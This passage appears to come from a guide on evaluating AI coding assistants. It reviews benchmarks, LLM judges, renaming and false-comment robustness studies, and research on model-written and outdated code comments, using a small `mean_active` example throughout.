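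The three best results look similar but measure different things. Under an all-or-nothing rule, an assistant that met each of ten checklist items with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, would pass all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 90% per item, it would pass 35% of the time. Real items aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a pass rate near 60% in SWE Atlas is a much stronger result than 60% of the points in RubberDuckBench.

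The figures fall further when a model must pass the same task on every attempt. Across all of SWE Atlas, which also includes writing tests and restructuring code, GPT-5.4 passed 43.5% of tasks in an average attempt and 29.2% in all three attempts. A programmer who asks once can expect roughly the first success rate, but can't know whether a second attempt would give the same answer.

The amount of exploration varies too. *SWE-QA* stopped its agents after 10 rounds of tool use, while some recent SWE Atlas runs allowed 500 steps.

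Models may score higher on projects that appeared in their training data. In *SWE-QA*, models averaged 68.6 on the 12 projects from the older SWE-bench and 65.0 on three from a newer set, which are less likely to have leaked into training data. The difference could also come from the projects themselves, since the newer group has only three. Zhang and colleagues class the SWE-QA projects as popular, so scores on them aren't directly comparable with scores on SWE-QA-Pro.

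Changing the judge can affect scores as much as changing the agent. With no access to the code, GPT-5.1 scored 61.4 in *SWE-QA* but 52.0 in *DEEPREPOQA* on the same questions, most likely because *DEEPREPOQA* replaced the single judge with a panel of three newer models. Human engineers gave GPT-5.1 in OpenHands 82.3, while the LLM judge, which was instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt, gave it 70.8.

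RubberDuckBench directly compares human and machine marking. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the three human markers reached 0.991. With an LLM judge, the figure was 0.709 and some scores were off by more than 20%, so Mohammad and colleagues kept to human marking. The human markers applied the rubrics consistently, but this is easier for people from the team that wrote them.

Other studies found LLM judges more reliable. Raghavendra and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5 with human markers on 200 yes-or-no checklist items and found agreement of 0.88 after correcting for chance. In *DEEPREPOQA*, the average marks of three LLM judges correlated at 0.972 with those of three human experts. These statistics measure different things, so they can't be compared directly with 0.709. But LLM judges are probably more reliable when they check one fact at a time, or when several judges' marks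 are averaged, than when a single judge decides how many points a partly wrong answer deserves.

### Narrow and broad questions

Programmers usually have no rubric, and writing one takes a lot of work. How much of that work they can avoid depends on how they word the question.

`mean_active` raises an error when given an empty list, because it tries to divide zero by zero. An assistant asked what the function returns in this case might say zero, which sounds reasonable but is wrong. Running one line of code, `mean_active([])`, is enough to check the answer.

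The answer to "Explain this module" (a module is a file of Python code) is much harder to check. It may contain twenty claims, some about behaviour, some about purpose and some too vague to test. Running the module may refute one of them and leave the rest unsettled. Omissions are even harder to find, because the reader would already have to know what belongs in the explanation.

Both extremes appear in SWE Atlas. One question is whether a packet in Scapy, a tool for building network packets, gets a new checksum (a number used to detect errors) after someone changes a byte in it. A few lines of code can answer that. Another is how the alert system in Grafana, a monitoring tool, behaves under stress: what it works on next, what a cancelled task leaves behind, whether results arrive out of order, and how all this compares with normal load. The checklist for that question has 11 items, and a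 reader without it could easily miss that an answer had skipped one.

Broad questions are still useful for learning unfamiliar code, because a narrow question requires knowing what to ask. The programmer can then turn the important claims in the broad answer into narrow questions that don't suggest the expected answer.

| Kind of question | A typical mistake | A wording that is easier to check |
|---|---|---|
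| Behaviour of the project's code | Describing what such code usually does | "What does it return for these four users?" |
| Behaviour of a library | Giving the general rule where it doesn't apply | "Can a key be missing here? Which line decides that?" |
| Value of a variable | Missing a step that changes it, or doesn't | "What is `total` after the fourth user?" |
| Where | Naming something similar in another file | "Give the exact name, file and line." |
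| Why | Offering a sensible reason that nobody recorded | "Which comment or document gives this reason?" |
| Architecture | Leaving out a component or connection | "Which functions call this one directly?" |
| Performance | Repeating general advice | "Which version is faster on this input?" |

The first wording in the table exposes the false claim that `mean_active` averages the active users' scores, but only because one of the four users is suspended. If none were suspended, the correct and incorrect descriptions would both imply a result of 25.

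## Testing whether names and comments are steering the answer

An assistant that wrongly answers 20 for the four users in the `mean_active` example may have relied on the function's name or comment, or it may have made an arithmetic mistake. To find out, a programmer can change the name or comment without changing what the program does, then ask the same question again. The correct answer stays the same, so if the model's answer changes consistently, it depended on the name or comment.

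### Changing the words but not the program

The simplest test replaces identifiers, the names that programmers give to functions and variables, with neutral labels and deletes the comments:

```python
def f1(a):
    b = 0
    for c in a:
        if c.suspended:
            continue
        b += c.score
    return b / len(a)
```

This still returns 15 for the four users. Other versions can add a false name or a false comment to the neutral one.

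| Version | Answer that the name or comment suggests |
|---|---|
| Original | 20, the mean over active users |
| Neutral labels, no comment | None |
| Neutral labels, but with the function called `highest_active` | 30, the highest active score |
| Neutral labels, with "divide by the number of active users" beside the last line | 20 |

A false name works best if it suggests an answer that nothing else would produce. `median_active` would be a poor choice, because the median of 10, 20 and 30 is also 20. Answers vary, so each version needs several runs. Each run should start in a fresh session, because a model that can see its earlier answer may repeat it. A coding agent could look up the old names in the project's version history, so it should work in a separate copy that leaves that history out.

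Whether renaming preserves behaviour depends on what else uses the name. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) developed Face/Off, a framework for renaming tests. In their standard test, they rename only what a piece of code itself defines and check that nothing but the names has changed. In the function above, `suspended` and `score` had to stay because other code defines them. Renaming them in that code too would usually work, but it fails if the program looks a name up from text at run time, as in `getattr(user, "suspended")`, or if the name has to match a database column or another program's data. In Python, a call that uses the parameter's name, such as `mean_active(users=team)`, also fails once the parameter is called `a`.

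Comments are safer to change than names, although a few tools read specially formatted comments and a program can read its own docstrings. Running the project's tests before and after the change catches many mistakes, but not those in code the tests never run.

### Shifts towards the false meaning

If the model answers 15 for the neutral version but 30 in eight out of ten runs when the function is called `highest_active`, the false name is very probably steering the answer. If the answers instead vary between 12, 18 and 25, the new name has made the model less reliable without pushing it toward a particular answer. Counting only right and wrong answers would hide this difference.

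Shen and colleagues measured both effects. Their study appeared in September 2026, but most of its models date from 2023 and 2024, and a few are older. They gave the models the same code under four naming conditions: the original names; names with similar meanings; neutral placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`; and names from an unrelated piece of code, the donor. The four tasks were to judge whether a description matched some code, find the code that fitted a description, summarise code in a sentence, and complete a partly written function. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini, except in the search task, where they are for OpenAI's Text-embedding-3. All scores are out of 100, but they measure different things.

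| Task | Original | Similar names | Neutral | Donor's names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a description (accuracy) | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| Searching (how high the right code ranks) | 91.5 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 47.2 |
| Summarising (overlap with a reference) | 17.8 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 13.7 |
| Completing (share that pass the tests) | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

The donor's names gave the lowest score for every model on every task. Neutral names also lowered scores, though less in code completion, where DeepSeek-Coder-V2's score rose slightly, from 86.2% to 89.4%.

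These drops could still come from losing useful names rather than from following false ones. To test this, Shen and colleagues asked models to choose between two descriptions of a piece of code, one of that code and one of the donor. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99.0% of the time with either the original names or neutral ones, but only 76.1% of the time with the donor's names. Llama 3 70B fell from 98.6% to 73.3% in the same comparison. Losing the original names made no difference here, so the false names must have led the models to choose the donor's description about a quarter of the time.

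In one completion task, the original function computed the average distance of numbers from their mean. GPT-3.5-turbo completed it correctly with the original names and with neutral ones. When the function was renamed `even_odd_count`, the model wrote code that counted even and odd numbers, although the line above computed a mean.

The function's name is probably the first thing to test. When Shen and colleagues changed one identifier at a time, renaming the function hurt summaries more than renaming a parameter or local variable, even though the function's name usually appeared only once.

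Shen and colleagues tried showing models examples of misleadingly named code with correct answers, and telling them to replace all names with neutral ones before answering. Both methods narrowed the gap for some models, but neither closed it. Training smaller models on code with neutral names also helped only partly. It raised CodeT5's summary score on code with misleading names from 11.7 to 15.0, but lowered its score on normal code from 22.6 to 20.9.

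### Other reasons for a changed answer

Some replacement names are hard to tell apart. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, had models predict the output of programming-contest solutions under several kinds of renaming. GPT-4o scored 82.9% with the original names and 82.3% with misleading ones, but 68.7% with names made of long strings of similar-looking characters. A test that used only such names would exaggerate how much the model relied on what names mean.

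Familiar names can also lead a model to an answer it has memorised. Le, Pham and colleagues gave the programs new inputs, chosen so that the correct outputs differed from those in the published dataset. GPT-4o still gave the published output for 13 of the contest programs with the original names, five with the similar-looking labels and two with misleading names. A renaming test can therefore lower a model's score by making it less likely to recall memorised answers, even if the model reads the renamed code just as well.

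When the model writes code as well as answering questions, *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) sorts each renamed item by whether the agent used only the new name, only the old one, both, or a name from neither set. This is more informative than checking whether the code runs. Code with the old name and code with an invented one will often both fail, but only the old name shows that the agent fell back on what it had learned in training.

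### False comments

Tests with false comments check whether comments also steer a model's answer. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, on 1,279 questions about short programs. In the main task, the models predicted a program's output, either immediately or after working through the code step by step. The table shows the average drop in accuracy relative to accuracy on the unaltered code.

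| Change to the code | Answering immediately | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| False comments | 24.1% | 14.9% |
| False messages in print statements | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| A comment with a plausible but wrong hint | 19.7% | 6.2% |
| Renaming, rewritten conditions and useless extra code together | 24.6% | 14.6% |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of 23.2%, is a weighted average in which the last row counts for half, so it doesn't measure the effect of false comments alone. The drops are also relative, so GPT-4o's 19.3% drop under false comments took its accuracy from about 69% to 56%. Step-by-step reasoning cut that drop to 5.0%, but it didn't help Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose drop was 20.4% without it and 21.7% with it.

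Lam and colleagues also told three models to ignore comments. When DeepSeek-V3 answered immediately, it scored 67.8% on one set of unaltered programs and 39.7% on the same programs with false comments. The instruction raised the second score to only 41.8%. When the model reasoned step by step, the instruction helped more, raising its score with false comments from 70.2% to 82.1%, still ten points below its score on the unaltered code. A programmer who suspects a comment is false does better to delete it than to tell the assistant to ignore it.

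Models trained to reason at length before answering resisted most false comments, but a wrong hint could still cause problems. On one set of questions, o3-mini's accuracy at high effort fell from 100% to about 72%, while DeepSeek-R1's fell by less than one point. QwQ-32B also lost little on average, but on four of 479 tasks it kept rechecking its work until it had written more than 32,000 tokens. All these models are from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current assistants follow a false comment.

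False comments can also influence a model's answers without lowering its score. In a second task, models had to find an input that would produce a given output, and false comments slightly raised the average score when models answered immediately. Lam and colleagues explain that many inputs count as correct in this task, and that the comments sometimes nudged models towards an easy one.

### People and small models on the same code

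People use names as shortcuts too. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared models with 50 computer science students from an earlier experiment. Both groups predicted the output of short Python and JavaScript functions, some of which were obfuscated (rewritten to be hard to read without changing what they do).

| | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
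|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Beginners | 34.2% | 26.7% | 26.3% |
| Intermediate students | 45.1% | 43.1% | 37.5% |
| Most experienced students | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |

Neutral names barely affected the two strongest models, but misleading names lowered each one's score by at least 10 points. Most of the DeepSeek model's drop was in JavaScript, where its score fell from 58% to 38%. In Python, it fell from 70% to 65%.

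The most experienced students did best when the names were misleading, and no model showed the same pattern. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen take this as a sign that experts reason from the structure of the code. They may be right, but these students were only part of a group of 50, and their answers were spread over five versions of the code, so a few lucky answers could account for much of the rise in their scores.

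All seven models in this comparison were small, at most about 8 billion weights, and five never scored above 24%. The comparison therefore doesn't show how a leading assistant compares with an experienced programmer.

The researchers also tested whether misleading names make models confidently wrong. They calculated a model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the words of its own answer, and called an error confident if this was well above the model's average. Confident errors were most common when the new names were far in meaning from the old ones and the model was unusually uncertain when it wrote the names. In those cases, 10.0% of answers were confident errors and 21.3% were correct. When neither condition held, 5.0% were confident errors and 31.7% were correct.

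But the 10.0% is only eight answers out of 80. Across 50 tasks, switching from neutral to misleading names raised the models' average confidence in their wrong answers on 24 tasks and lowered it on 26. So misleading names sometimes produce confident errors, but they don't reliably make a model more confident.

### Agents in altered repositories

A coding agent can look for other evidence when a name is missing or false. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* tests this by renaming a whole project consistently. The agent sees only the new names, while a translation program converts its commands back and runs them on the original code. This avoids many of the problems that renaming causes when a program looks up names at run time.

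The researchers used 144 questions about three projects from *SWE-QA*. Renaming lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score from 70.4 to 66.4 out of 100, and the agent took 18% more actions. DeepSeek-v4-Flash's score fell only from 73.0 to 72.5, but it took 41% more actions. An agent can apparently make up for unfamiliar names by exploring more, so anyone running this test on an agent should compare its tool calls as well as its answers.

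Renaming did more harm on *SWE-bench Verified*, where three models' repair rates fell by 6.0 to 7.4 percentage points. Some of that loss probably comes from memorisation. GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of 110 newer repair tasks (17.3%) both before and after a set of changes that included renaming. This suggests that the changes didn't in themselves make the tasks much harder, and that familiar names had been helping the models on the older ones. However, with only one model and so few solved tasks, this check could have missed a modest effect.

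In *REPOMIRAGE*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) left variable names alone and changed how a project's files fit together. They routed import statements, which tell Python where to find other code, through a chain of four intermediate files. They renamed the file that needed repair, put a module with the old name in its place, and added near-copies as decoys. They also moved fixed values from the code into separate data files. They then checked that each altered project behaved as before.

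Eight models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked as agents on the same bugs in both versions. On average they repaired 66.8% of the bugs in the original projects and 49.8% in the altered ones, and the number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6's repair rate fell the least in relative terms, from 75.2% to 63.2%, while GPT-4.1's fell by more than half, from 38.4% to 18.2%.

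These results mean something different from those of the renaming tests. In a normal project, an import statement is a good guide to where code is, and following a chain of four files is extra work for anyone. The drop shows that the agents depended on having relevant information close at hand, not that they were using cues they should have ignored.

Li and colleagues also report an average of 25.3% on a further set of tasks in the altered projects. Some of these were bug repairs, but in others the agent had to restore a missing link in the import chain, identify which of several similar files actually runs, or match labels to values. The fall from 66.8% to 25.3% therefore reflects new tasks as well as altered projects. When the researchers gave GPT-5 a short description of how they had rearranged a project, its success at restoring links rose from 11.1% to 81.9%, so it could make most of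 these repairs once it knew how the files were connected but rarely worked that out itself.

### How much weight names deserve

A model should still use names, because most names in real code are roughly right and some questions can't be answered well without them. Le, Pham and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise the code for a game of Minesweeper. It identified the game from code with the original names, but when the names were neutral it described updates to a grid line by line, which was much less useful but not false. Across a set of similar programs, neutral names lowered its score for such summaries from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. The drop was only from 73.4 to 70.1 for contest programs, whose names are often single letters anyway.

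Names also matter less when the code nearby settles the question. Shen and colleagues asked three models what type of data, such as text or a list, each of 317 variables held. The type was clear from the surrounding code. Giving the variable a neutral or misleading name changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. They changed only one name in each piece of code, whereas the main experiments changed every name that was safe to change. This may explain part of the smaller effect.

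A programmer should therefore choose a question whose answer depends only on what the code does, such as what `mean_active` returns. If the assistant's answer changes when the function is renamed, that is a fault. A change in its guess about why somebody wrote the function may be reasonable, since the name is one of the few clues to the author's intention.

The test shows which cues an answer depends on for that model, code and question, but not how the model computes the answer. A model that gives 15 under every name might have worked through the loop, or it might have recognised a familiar pattern in the code's structure. A model whose answer changes with the names may still have worked out what the code does.

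Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 corrected misleading names every time in readable code, but kept the same kind of false names when restoring obfuscated code. It would call a force `attraction` in the code and correctly describe it as repulsion in a comment beside it. This combination appeared in 15 of the 17 outputs he checked for it.

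Telling the model to verify or cross-check the names made no difference in any of nine runs. Asking it to write a fresh implementation instead reduced the share of outputs with false names from 100% to 20% for one program and to zero for another. The study is small, and its single author scored the comments himself, knowing which names were false. Still, the model's comments in those outputs described the operation correctly, so someone who looked only at the names would have wrongly concluded that it had misread the program.

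## Having the assistant write comments

In Guzmán Lorenzo's study, the model's comments were more reliable than the names in the code beside them. Programmers ask models to comment undocumented code, and models also add comments unasked while writing new code. Unlike a comment on existing code, which can only describe it, a comment written along with new code may also have influenced the lines that follow it.

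### What to ask for

The prompt "Add comments to this file" leaves most decisions to the model. It could comment on each line, each block of related lines, or each function as a whole.

| Placement | A possible comment in `mean_active` | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the last line | "Divide the total by the number of users" | Repeats the code |
| Above the loop | "Add up the scores, leaving out suspended users" | Omits the division |
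| At the head of the function | "Return the active users' total score divided by the number of all users" | Becomes false if either part of the calculation changes |

Comments on single lines are easy to check but often useless to anyone who knows the language. A docstring has to describe what the lines do together, so it is more informative, but the model has more chances to get it wrong.

Comments also differ in whether they describe what the code does or explain why. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "Sort the array", which restates the next line, with a comment explaining that a method suits the problem because the same subproblems keep coming up. An assistant can write the first kind from the code alone, but may need information from elsewhere to write the second.

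In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) found mistakes that show what happens when a model has too little context. They had three models document 180 public Java methods (functions that belong to a class), giving each model only the method itself, and checked all 540 comments by hand. At least half of StarCoder's comments contained a false statement, as did a third of GPT-3's and a fifth of GPT-4's. Those models are long out of date, but the kinds of mistake they made are still worth knowing. All four examples come from GPT-3.

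| Mistake | What the comment claimed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Invented intent | A method for 7z archives accepts any compression type on a list | The developers supported only four types |
| Invented reference | A method returns the options added with `addOption` | The relevant classes had no such method |
| Missing context | The returned object records positions in the source code | The object's class, which the model hadn't seen, had no such fields |
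| Misread code | A non-positive input causes an error | The code returned the special value "not a number" |

An agent that opens the surrounding files could avoid the second and third mistakes. Avoiding the first would require some record of what the developers intended, and the fourth happened even though the relevant lines were visible.

More context can also make comments worse. Mitra, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Design-Aware Context in Large Language Models for Code Comment Generation*, gave five models each file's syntax tree, which lists its grammatical structure in detail. The comments became less like those that professionals had labelled useful, probably because the trees were so long that they left less room for better material.

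### Measuring quality

The traditional measure is overlap with a reference comment, usually the one a developer wrote. BLEU, the best-known version, counts the short runs of words the two share. *Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports that BLEU ranked the models in almost the reverse of the human raters' order. The table gives results for one-sentence comments on Java methods. SIT is an older system built only to summarise code.

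| Author of the comments | BLEU (out of 100) | Share a classifier flagged as inconsistent with the code | Human rating for consistency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human developers | – | 15.05% | 3.35 |
| SIT | 22.54 | 23.65% | 3.28 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 14.59 | 3.95% | 3.44 |
| Text-davinci-003 | 17.49 | 3.65% | 3.57 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 14.73 | 2.91% | 3.70 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 12.39 | 2.31% | 3.79 |
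| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12.91 | 1.30% | 3.96 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 11.24 | 0.52% | 4.02 |

Scoring a comment by its overlap with a reference comment penalises a model for using different words or adding detail. A single wrong word barely lowers the score, and the reference itself may be wrong. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a popular Java library, where the documentation of `startsWithAny` described the matching as case-insensitive when it was case-sensitive. The developers corrected the documentation by changing one word. A generated comment that repeated the old text exactly would have received a perfect score.

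Kang and colleagues tried nine automatic methods on 141 of GPT-3's comments, and none had a statistically significant relationship with the comments' accuracy. The methods included asking a model directly, BLEU, and one of the newer measures that compare meanings instead of words. A sample of 141 could miss a weak relationship, but a weak one would be of little use for filtering out false comments.

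Another option is to check whether a comment documents every parameter and return value, as one test in *CelloAI Benchmarks* (2026) does. This reliably catches missing entries but doesn't check whether the existing ones are correct.

We can't use overlap to compare models with developers, because overlap is measured against the developers' own comments. Yang, Mao and colleagues therefore used a classifier trained to label a comment as consistent or inconsistent with its code. On 4,985 Java methods, it labeled 15.05% of the developers' comments inconsistent, and no more than 4% of the comments by any of the six language models.

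The classifier learned from 40,688 examples taken from the histories of Java projects. If developers had changed a method and its comment together, the old comment paired with the new code counted as inconsistent, and if they had changed only the method, the comment counted as consistent. But developers also revise comments for reasons other than inconsistency. Zhong, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *CCISOLVER*, checked 600 of the "inconsistent" examples in what appears to be the same dataset and found that 45.67% were not inconsistent. In most of those cases, the developers had only added or removed some detail, so the classifier had partly learned to recognise comments that somebody would later want to reword.

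Its low figures for language models are also suspicious. On test examples from the same dataset, 92.43% of its flags agreed with the labels and it caught 80.69% of the inconsistent comments, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 6% of the consistent ones. It flagged only 0.52% of GPT-4 Turbo's comments, less than a tenth of that rate. The classifier evidently responds differently to model-written comments than to the human-written ones it was trained on, so the 0.52% isn't an error rate. The human comments were also at a disadvantage, because the dataset kept only the first sentence of each.

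The human ratings also favored the models over the developers, but by less than the classifier did. Thirty-six students rated comments on 357 of the methods without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred all six language models to the developers, although StarCoder2's lead on consistency was only 0.09 points. But raters can miss false statements. The code that makes `startsWithAny` case-sensitive is in another function, so a rater who saw only the method could easily have given the false documentation a high mark. An average of 4.02 also doesn't show how many comments contain a false statement. The study is decent evidence that models write short summaries at least as well as the average open-source developer, but it doesn't show that 96% or more of their comments are accurate.

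### Turning a comment into a test

Kang and colleagues checked comments for accuracy by having a model write tests from them and running the tests on the code. Tests based on accurate comments passed significantly more often than tests based on comments that misdescribed the code's behaviour.

A test can fail because the test is wrong, so CASCADE, the tool by Kiecker and colleagues, also checks the test. Suppose the docstring of `mean_active` is "Return the mean score of active users". A model reads the docstring and writes a test that expects 20 for the four users, but the existing function returns 15, so the test fails. The model then writes a new version of the function from the docstring alone. If the new version returns 20 and passes, the test probably matches the docstring, and CASCADE reports a mismatch. It reports nothing if any other test passes on the old function and fails on the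 new one.

In Java, C# and Rust projects, CASCADE found 13 previously unreported mismatches between comments and code, and developers have since fixed 10 of them. It can't determine whether the comment or the code is wrong. A comment it doesn't flag may still be inaccurate, because the researchers accepted more missed mismatches to get fewer false alarms.

Asking a model directly was less dependable. GPT-4.1-mini usually answered "no" when asked whether `startsWithAny` and its documentation were inconsistent, but it sometimes also answered "no" when asked whether they were *consistent*.

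Tests of this kind work only for claims about behaviour, not for reasons.

### Code that disappears

A model that adds comments by writing out the whole file again may leave out some of the code. Mitra and colleagues saw this in C and C++ libraries. GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini dropped macros, which are named pieces of text that the compiler substitutes into the code. DeepSeek-R1 and Codestral left out whole functions, and DeepSeek-R1 also replaced function bodies with an ellipsis. The losses grew with file size and were worst for DeepSeek-R1 and Codestral and mildest for o3 and o4-mini. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better, but checking for missing code takes so little effort that it is still worth doing.

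Mitra and colleagues measured the loss by removing all comments and whitespace from both versions and dividing the new file's size by the original's. A ratio of 0.9 means about a tenth of the code is gone. The ratio can stay near 1 if the model deleted one part and added another of similar length, so it is safer to check that the remaining text is identical in both versions.

In Python, the comparison also has to remove docstrings and keep the indentation. If a model moved the last line of `mean_active` inside the loop, a comparison that ignores whitespace would find no difference, but the function would stop after the first active user and return 10 / 4 = 2.5.

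The loss can also be prevented. *Code Needs Comments* (2024) describes a method in which a program copies each line of code from the original and the model generates only the comment lines. A coding agent can get much the same result by inserting comments through small edits. The version control diff should then contain only new comments.

### Reasons that the code does not contain

The code of `mean_active` shows that it leaves out suspended users, but not why. Their scores may be unreliable, or a customer may have asked for the exclusion. Unless the assistant has another record of the reason, any reason it gives is a guess.

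Issue reports can contain information that belongs in a comment but is hard to get from the code. In *Issue Retrieval and Verification Enhanced Supplementary Code Comment Generation*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 443 methods with comments containing such information from ten open-source projects. One method pauses a consumer, a program that receives messages from a server. Its comment explained that a paused consumer stops requesting new messages. Given only the code, ChatGPT restated that the method pauses the consumer. An issue report contained the missing fact, but ChatGPT still didn't produce the right comment when the whole report was pasted in.

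The researchers' tool, IsComment, therefore splits the job into steps. A model first picks out sentences from the issue report about what the method does, why it does it, how it affects performance, what its terms mean and how to use it. It then writes a comment for each kind of information it found. Finally, the tool discards generated sentences that are unrelated to the code or don't resemble anything in the issue report. With GPT-4o, this raised the share of the developers' comments covered by the generated ones from 35.8% to 88.4%.

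That result shows what a model can do when somebody has written the information down. It shows little about how often reasons are written down, because Zou and colleagues kept only comments that shared more than 70% of their words with a sentence in the issue report. The final filter is also weaker than it sounds, because it measures similarity, and a sentence that reverses a rule can still be very similar to the original.

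Design documents can help in the same way. Mitra and colleagues gave a model a function that decides which of two timers comes first and breaks ties by comparing ID numbers. With only the code, the model described how the function works and added a likely purpose for the tie-break. When it also had the project's design documents, it warned that the function relies on the ID numbers never restarting from zero, which is far more useful to someone about to change the code.

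The researchers also timed 22 computer science students as they repaired bugs. The students took an average of 34.4 minutes without comments, 26.4 with the developers' own comments, 19.8 with comments that o3 wrote from the code, and 17.1 when o3 also had the design documents. The paper's headline figure of a 35% reduction is the drop from 26.4 to 17.1 minutes. Giving o3 the design documents as well as the code reduced the time by only about 13% compared with giving it the code alone. With GPT-4o's comments, the students were barely faster than with the developers' comments when the model had the design documents, and no faster when it didn't.

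Comments were unusually helpful in the experiment because the models wrote them before the researchers inserted the bugs. The comments described the correct code, so any mismatch between them and the code pointed towards the bug. If an assistant comments on code that is already faulty, it may describe the fault as if it were intended.

When asking for reasons, a programmer can tell the assistant to name the issue or document behind each one and to leave out any reason that has no such source. This matters more for comments than for chat answers, because a comment stays in the file after the conversation is gone, and a later reader will probably mistake an invented reason for the author's own.

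### Comments that go stale

Suppose somebody fixes `mean_active` so that it divides by the number of active users. A docstring that correctly described the old calculation is now false. An assistant that sees only the new version can notice that the code and docstring disagree, but can't easily tell which one is out of date. If it also sees the old version, the answer is fairly obvious. The best time to update a comment is therefore when the code changes.

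*LLMCup* (Ge, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that gives a model the old code, the new code and the old comment, and tells it to update the comment with as few changes as possible. The model writes four versions, and a separate ranking model chooses one. In an example from Android's development tools, a method was changed to return true or false instead of a list of names. Two older tools left the outdated description in place, while LLMCup with GPT-4o wrote that the method returns true if it succeeds.

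On 8,125 test cases, LLMCup's comment exactly matched the developers' new one 38.3% of the time, compared with 25.7% and 17.7% for the older tools. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4o, which reached 37.0% without the ranking model. But an exact match is an odd standard for success. In the Android example, the developers' new comment didn't mention the return value, so LLMCup's more informative comment counted as a failure. On average, human raters preferred LLMCup's comments to the developers'.

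Zhong and colleagues split the work differently in their system, CCISolver: a small classifier looks for comments that a code change has made false, and a language model rewrites only those. The classifier reached an F1 score of 89.54%, a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. People judged about 65% of the rewritten comments successful, against 59% for the best earlier system. Detection worked fairly well, but about one in three repairs failed, so a programmer still had to check them.

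Coding agents often write documentation, but they may not use it to check their work. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) examined 557 sessions from SWE-chat and 33,097 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) by agents. Documentation changed in 41.5% of the pull requests. When a pull request changed both code and documentation over several steps, agents changed the code first 4.7 times as often as they changed the documentation first.

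In the sessions, 60.5% of the agents' interactions with documentation involved files meant for agents, such as standing instructions and the agents' own plans and notes. Only 1.3% involved references describing how to call the code. Gao and Chen saw no agent explicitly check code against documentation. After consulting a document, agents ran a test within their next three actions 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% at other points.

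These logs don't show what a model may have checked in its reasoning. The researchers also counted only separate documentation files, not docstrings or inline comments. Still, it would be unwise to assume an agent will notice a stale comment by itself, and the earlier experiments show that a false comment can lead a model to a wrong answer.

### Comments a model writes with its own code

When an assistant writes a new function, a comment can influence only the code that comes after it, even though the comments can look like a record of the assistant's thinking. A language model writes from beginning to end, and each word can depend only on the text before it. If a model wrote `mean_active` in one go, it wrote `continue` before "skip suspended users", so the comment can't have caused that instruction, though it could have influenced the division on the last line. A docstring comes before all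 of the function's code and could have influenced any of it.

Accurate comments already in the context can help a model write correct code. In an example from *Revisiting the Role of Natural Language Code Comments in Code Translation* (2026), the model Granite's translation of a short Python program into Java failed some tests until a GPT model added comments to the Python code. Three of those comments were enough to produce a correct translation. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) reports that models trained on code with comments fixed two to three times as many bugs when comments were available.

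In both cases, the comments came from someone or something other than the model. Pan and colleagues asked whether comments also matter when a model writes them itself. They first looked at the commenting habits of 88 models on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and counted a success when a model solved a problem on its first attempt.

Commenting had no clear link with success. Comments made up 0.1% of OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B's output and 71.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, yet the two models solved 81.0% and 81.5% of the problems, respectively. Individual models also commented in much the same way on problems they solved and problems they failed. In a smaller group of 13 models, the better ones tended to explain their choices more often, but this relationship wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With so few models, the analysis could have missed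 a real relationship.

Such comparisons can't settle whether comments help, because the models differ in many other ways. So the researchers changed the comments directly. They had three stronger models, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Opus 4.7, begin their solutions with a block of comments. They then placed that block at the start of a weaker model's output and let the weaker model continue. They paired each stronger model with four weaker ones, for 12 pairings, and compared each weaker model's results with its own results on the same problems without the block.

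| Comments placed before the weaker model's code | Average change in problems solved, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| From a correct solution | +17.2 |
| The same comments with the lines in random order | +11.7 |
| From a solution that failed | About 0 |
| For a different problem | −20.8 |
| Random text of the same length | −17.9 |

The result for failed solutions is weaker evidence than it looks. The stronger models couldn't solve those problems, and the weaker models solved hardly any of them with or without help, so comments had little room to change the results in either direction. For a better test, Pan and colleagues took the correct comments by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and had a model introduce a single error, such as the wrong algorithm or one wrong step, while keeping the length and tone. Qwen3-8B solved 53.6% of these problems without comments, 70.8% with the correct ones and 48.2%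 with the corrupted ones. The other three models also solved about as many problems with corrupted comments as with none.

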